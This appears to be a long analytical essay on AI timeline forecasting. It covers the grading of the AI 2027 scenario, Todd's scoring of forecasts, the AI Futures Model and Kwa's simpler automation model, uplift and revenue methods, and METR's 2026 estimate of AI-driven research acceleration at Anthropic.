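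Another reason Astral Codex Ten rejects the short-horizon anchor is that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but it is not yet AGI. The review also considers a horizon of years unlikely, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. This leaves something like the medium-horizon anchor, and removing all the others barely changes the model's forecast date.

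The argument relies on equating the length of tasks AI can complete with Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. A model trained mostly on short problems might learn to complete long tasks, as Cotra suggested. Success at tasks lasting several hours could even be evidence for a short horizon, if developers achieved it mainly with quick feedback.

Reasoning models also complicate the claim that progress followed the expected path. According to Astral Codex Ten, they are too small a change to count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky predicted. But the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose more than twice as fast with reasoning models as with models without reasoning, while final training runs hardly grew. A forecast based only on physical compute would have missed this speedup, whereas one based on effective compute can include it as faster algorithmic progress,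 though only after researchers have measured the gain.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attached dates to many measurable quantities so that readers could check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared 15 quantitative predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. It gave each a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months after publication to reach a level that the scenario had forecast for two months after, a pace of about a third.

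| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Length of coding task AI completes with 80% success | Central trajectory of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
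| Growth in compute | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | Several times larger than GPT-4.5 | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising from the start of the scenario | Behind pace |

Overall, progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions came true on schedule, including coding agents that could work more independently and personal assistants that struggled to attract users. One exception was the leading developer's advantage over its rivals. The scenario put it at three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project estimated that it was actually no more than two.

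The 65 per cent figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which had mostly grown as expected. A simple average of all 15 gives a pace of 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The graders did not want compute to dominate, so they averaged within categories first, which gives 58 to 66 per cent. Their main uncertainty about AGI is how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI.

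The missed forecast about training runs supports that choice. Dean had expected the fictional company to finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, about eight times as much compute as Grok 4 used. The largest known run fell much further behind the scenario than AI's abilities did. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but a planner who relied on public estimates of training compute would have thought the scenario was less accurate than it was.

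Whether progress on task length was faster or slower than forecast depends on the baseline. It was slightly faster than the central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

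The estimate rose in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If that is an average since April 2025, progress must have been faster in 2026 than in 2025. The average was 65 per cent after nine months, so for it to reach 80 per cent, the middle of the new range, after sixteen months, progress in the last seven months must have almost matched the scenario's pace.

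Some quantities grew faster than *AI 2027* projected. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. How much AI speeds up research is still disputed. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, while *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half.

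### Benchmark tasks and real work

The length of tasks AI can complete may have fallen behind the forecast since the February grading. The central trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd judged that AI was on track for about 6 hours on METR's measure at the same success rate, which is a twentieth as long. However, METR's measurements become less reliable as AI completes longer tasks.

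Naam (2026), an outside critic, found a still larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared the original *AI 2027* scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and Epoch AI's capabilities index were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

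Part of the gap might come from the error in the original *AI 2027* curve. Naam attributes the gap to real work having incomplete instructions and success that is harder to define than on a benchmark. Many compute forecasts use benchmarks to decide how close AI is to a threshold, but a model could reach a threshold on METR's tasks well before it could do the corresponding work in a company.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

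Most other forecasters expected less progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with developments over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

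| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
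| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list | About 2054 | An apparent solution to one in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems solved by October |

Few of these forecasts used compute. Forecasters on the panels and in the surveys estimated scores, revenue and dates directly, without having to say how much training compute they expected. *AI 2027* included a detailed compute forecast, and Todd counts it among the most accurate. His own March 2025 article also relied on scaling. He argued that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for agents would all keep improving AI until 2028, and they had done so up to October 2026.

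This record gives some support to forecasting from trends in scale, but it does not test whether AGI arrives at a particular compute threshold. Todd correctly identified what would drive progress but underestimated how much AI would improve at both programming and mathematics. He gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, the midpoint between 6 and 14 points a year is 10, which would have given a rise of 15 points over 18 months instead of 21. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20, so a benchmark can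 look nearly impossible until shortly before AI masters it.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others had expected little effect on total output or employment by this date, and he found no effect. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might prove too high. A forecast can underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and still be roughly right about its economic effects, which is one reason to forecast the dates of AGI and transformative AI separately.

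### How much the scores can settle

Fifteen predictions are a small sample, and they are not independent. A single better model can score higher on several benchmarks, complete longer tasks and bring in more revenue, so forecasters who underestimated that improvement would be wrong about all of these. The graders combined the compute predictions into one category, which partly corrects for this, but the remaining categories also influence one another.

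The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Todd graded his own forecasts along with other people's. They published their misses and much of their reasoning, so others can check the results. They also had to choose which predictions counted, how to combine them and which curve to compare with reality. The grade also depends on the measure used. It is much worse on Naam's measure of real work than on METR's tasks, although both concern how long AI can work successfully.

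Even the arrival of AGI would only partly settle which forecasts were right. Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030. If it arrived by then, the result would favour a 50 per cent forecast over Cotra's by about six to one; if it did not, the result would favour Cotra's by less than two to one. The same date can also fit two incompatible accounts of why AGI arrived then. Crox's rerun reaches full automation in 2034 with Davidson's threshold and faster growth, and in 2032 with a much lower threshold and the original growth. If AGI arrived in 2033, forecasters would need to know how much effective compute its developer had used before they could tell which account was closer.

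## Thresholds set by measured performance, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which uses AI systems' past test results to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the post that introduced it, argues that these results had become better evidence about the threshold than comparisons with the human brain. Over the next eleven months the project added other measures of performance, and its forecast dates moved several years earlier.

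### Time horizons

The first version of the model relied on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve that relates an AI model's chance of success to the time people needed. An AI model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an 80 per cent chance of success.

METR had extrapolated the trend by assuming that time horizons would keep doubling at regular intervals. In the AI Futures Model, time horizons depend on effective compute instead. They grow more slowly if developers run short of chips or researchers, and faster if AI speeds up research. Each doubling can also take less effective compute than the one before. The project reasons that AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth would never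 reach.

A forecaster then chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's first choice was three years at 80 per cent success. The threshold is the effective compute at which the extrapolated curve reaches that horizon. It serves the same purpose as 10^36 FLOP in Davidson's model.

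### From coding to superintelligence

The simulation has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, and the second with AI that can do all AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace a leading company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can carry out all AI research without human researchers |
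| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The second stage depends on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company still has to decide which ones are worth the compute. If AI already has good taste when it masters coding, this stage is short.

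In the third stage, ideas become harder to find while AI gets better at finding them. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise the acceleration fades until developers add compute. In the simulations, the time between the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence ranges from a few months to a long delay. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would within three.

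### Why the first dates were later

The project's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, had given 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The new model gave 2032. Most of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

Suppose full automation of coding is six years away at the present pace. It would take three years if AI doubled the average pace along the way, and five if AI raised it by only 20 per cent. The forecasters said this change to the model had moved their dates more than any new test results had.

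The forecasters adjusted the model's output using their own judgment. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% probability to dates before mid-2027 and another 10% to dates after 2085.

### The circularity in effective compute

Effective compute includes algorithmic efficiency, which researchers measure by comparing performance. A forecaster who uses effective compute to predict performance is therefore using a quantity that already depends on performance.

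Disagreement about algorithmic progress need not change the forecast date. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 1.5 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Getting there takes 10.4 doublings, or about three and a half years. Two forecasters who disagree about algorithmic progress will disagree about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute this represents, but they will get the same date because both calculate it from the horizon's doubling time.

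| | Efficiency grows 2-fold a year | Efficiency grows 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute, if physical compute grows 5-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Orders of magnitude still needed | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Wait | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Wait if growth in physical compute drops to 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 4.1 years |

In the last row, the measurement of efficiency does matter. If growth in compute slows while algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a forecaster who credits algorithms with most of the past progress expects a shorter delay than one who credits compute. The measurement also matters when AI speeds up research, because that changes software progress without changing the supply of chips.

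The circularity also makes the threshold hard to check, because people can confirm it by observing that AI reached a certain amount of effective compute only if they have measured algorithmic efficiency on some other test. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines ability. They made the Epoch Capabilities Index the default display on the model's website and treated each order of magnitude of effective compute as worth a fixed number of points. In practice, their threshold is therefore a level of performance that compute and research help AI reach.

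### One assumption about growth

Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing one input could move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before.

Titotal had made a similar complaint about the model behind *AI 2027*, whose date depended largely on whether doubling times shrank. In the AI Futures Model, doublings can also get harder. If ten doublings remain and the first takes four months, all ten take 40 months at a steady pace, but about 64 months if each takes 10 per cent longer than the last.

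Kwa thought researchers could not define time horizons well enough to settle the question. He preferred to estimate directly the share of AI research that AI can do.

### A model with eight inputs

In February 2026, Kwa published a replacement in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 inputs, whereas the AI Futures Model has 33, and he spent about 15 hours building it and writing it up. It leaves out time horizons and research taste. The share of AI research that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute, E:

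f = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises beyond that point. The automated share follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute and approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest that keeps a share between zero and one. With this curve, once AI does most of the work, each further gain in effective compute automates about the same fraction of what remains.

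He let 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. The table shows how much effective compute each level of automation then requires, as a multiple of H.

| Share automated | Speed-up of research labour | Fast automation (1/v = 1.5) | Middle (2.85) | Slow (4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 17 | 67 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 520 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 990 | 490,000 | 240 million |

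The speed-ups equal 1/(1 − f), the lower end of Davidson's range for the gain in output when people move to the remaining tasks. This formula, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, assumes that AI does its share of the work almost instantly.

Software efficiency, S, then improves according to

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The equation closely resembles Davidson's, but automation enters through the 1 − f term.

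Most of the inputs are educated guesses. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. At the midpoints of his ranges, effective compute must grow about two millionfold to raise automation from 37.5 to 99 per cent. If it kept growing at the initial combined rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. His simulations, which also account for slower compute growth, research becoming harder and AI's help with research, give a median of 2032.

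The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two models are so different. Kwa's date barely depends on how productive AI could become beyond human level, since he assumed no special acceleration in time horizons, that AI never automates everything, and that automated work cannot substitute for the remaining human work. His formula pushes the other way in one respect, because it lets extra compute make up for a shortage of researchers more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

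His date depends most on β and the speed of automation. A β of 0.9 gives about 2034, and he found that both had to be unfavourable to delay 99 per cent automation beyond 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model would give superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. But he could not test the model on the past, because AI had done very little AI research before 2025. The model also needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, so the circularity in effective compute remains.

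### Shorter dates in April

The AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. The first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), gave earlier dates because AI had improved at coding faster than expected. METR had released a new version of its test with more long tasks and fewer flawed ones, and newer models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

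Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold for an Automated Coder from a time horizon of three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at a constant rate, his two changes shorten the wait from 66 months to about 42. The faster doubling accounts for 18 of those 24 months and the lower threshold for 6.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of threshold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons at 50 per cent success are about 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. It estimates that they are a half to a third as long on tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' work as on METR's. A 20-fold difference is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate. A forecaster predicting when AI will replace engineers has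 to decide which of these task sets resembles engineers' work.

### Uplift

By August, Lifland and colleagues no longer wanted to set the threshold by time horizons alone, acknowledging that they did not know which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

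An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolated uplift minus 1, which it expected to grow roughly exponentially. If u is today's uplift, d the doubling time of uplift minus 1, and U the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, the wait is

t = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates:

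| Inputs | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift already 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift only 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model, and using it delays the forecast date by less than four months. The method's main attraction is that people can disagree about what full automation requires and still roughly agree on the date. Disagreement about today's uplift is a bigger problem. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026.

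Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if a fourfold uplift applied to all of an employee's work, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Staff may have been counting only the gain in their coding, or in the quantity of code they produced. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI multiplies code output by eight, research labour increases by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, under a standard economic formula.

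Anthropic's surveys also gave the shortest estimate of the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The project adjusted this to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, had raised the last figure. If respondents exaggerated consistently, that would affect the level of uplift more than its growth rate. Kokotajlo still chose 5 months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought progress was slower.

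### Revenue

The other new measure was the leading AI company's annualised revenue. Past revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project extended this relationship and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion in revenue a year. Anthropic had about $65 billion in September 2026, so its revenue would have to grow 15-fold. That would take about 14 months at its past rate of tenfold a year, or 18 months at sixfold, the middle of the range the project used. Revenue is easy to measure and reflects what customers find useful. But it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so a company could earn $1 trillion a year without automating its own engineers.

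The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs for all three, however, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced such choices. Their overall forecasts in August assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
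|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 in April. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the first such report by outside researchers on a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*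 (2026), that METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples between 1.1 and 2.9.

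Readers cannot check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

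In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, says the missing material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. The missing material therefore concerns the two points a forecaster most needs to know, which are what is causing the acceleration and whether it can continue.

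Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. The company has to recognise "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might be about to meet this condition, while Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

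### How twofold became 1.7-fold

From METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, the AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Simple arithmetic leads to about the same figure:

increase due to AI = 1 + share due to AI × (total increase − 1)

With a total of 1.9 and a share of 80 per cent, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Splitting the growth factor proportionally gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Both inputs are uncertain, so these figures are less precise than they look.

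The total falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) explained part of the trend in METR's graph differently, fitting a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Tadepalli attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI.

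| Case | Total increase | Share due to AI | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate from AECI | 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos, then faster growth | 1.63 | 80% | 1.5 |
| METR's estimate, with AI causing half | 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |

Even the lowest of these cases matches the top of the range that some close observers had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

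### What the speed-up implies about labour

Cotra pointed out that doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, because ability depends on training compute as well as software, and the AI researchers' work does not directly add chips. To double the overall pace, software would have to improve three times as fast if it had contributed as much as compute to past progress, or two and a half times as fast if it had contributed twice as much. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

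Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Improvements also become harder to find at a faster rate than before, which raises her estimate to about 10. She noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The similar figures offer some support for her estimate, but Redwood had distrusted this kind of evidence in the spring.

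The calculation is sensitive to how much labour matters. Kwa gave labour an exponent of at most 0.35, while Cotra used 0.5. With 0.35, the required uplift is between 7 and 23 even if improvements do not get harder. If labour matters still less, the required uplift becomes implausibly large, and the acceleration probably has some other cause.

A labour uplift of 10 corresponds to 90 per cent automation in Kwa's model. AI would reach that level at the start of 2029, assuming constant growth and the midpoints of his ranges. If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached it more than two years earlier.

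### A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Model's dates had been late because it assumed that AI would help little until it could do all the coding. The METR report contradicted that assumption. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

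They extrapolated it in several ways to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
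| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last method, the project ran its existing model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because the remaining simulations had slower growth. Filtering is a standard way to learn from new data, but here it left only a small and unusual group of simulations. The model gave METR's estimate such a low probability that the model's structure may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. The project looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

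All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially slowed AI down. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than anyone else on the team, had given even odds of one before 2029.

The six methods support one another less than six independent methods would, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. A mistake about one company would therefore affect nearly all the dates. Several methods also assume that a trend less than two years old will last another year. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

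### Forecasts without a compute threshold

Other forecasters give dates without estimating compute. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction a year later. The previous year's report, by its own scoring, got two of ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong.

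The most systematic alternative is a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

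The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so their median without that assumption is closer to 2057.

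The definition cannot explain much of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding. It has to match the best people at virtually everything. The panel, however, requires a commercial product and agreement among its members, which could make its dates some years later. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, long before METR's report on Anthropic.

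Forecasters also disagreed about how fast time horizons would grow. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours by 2030. That implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, compared with seven months in METR's long-term trend and the four months Kokotajlo assumed. Before the survey closed, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview had almost reached the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.
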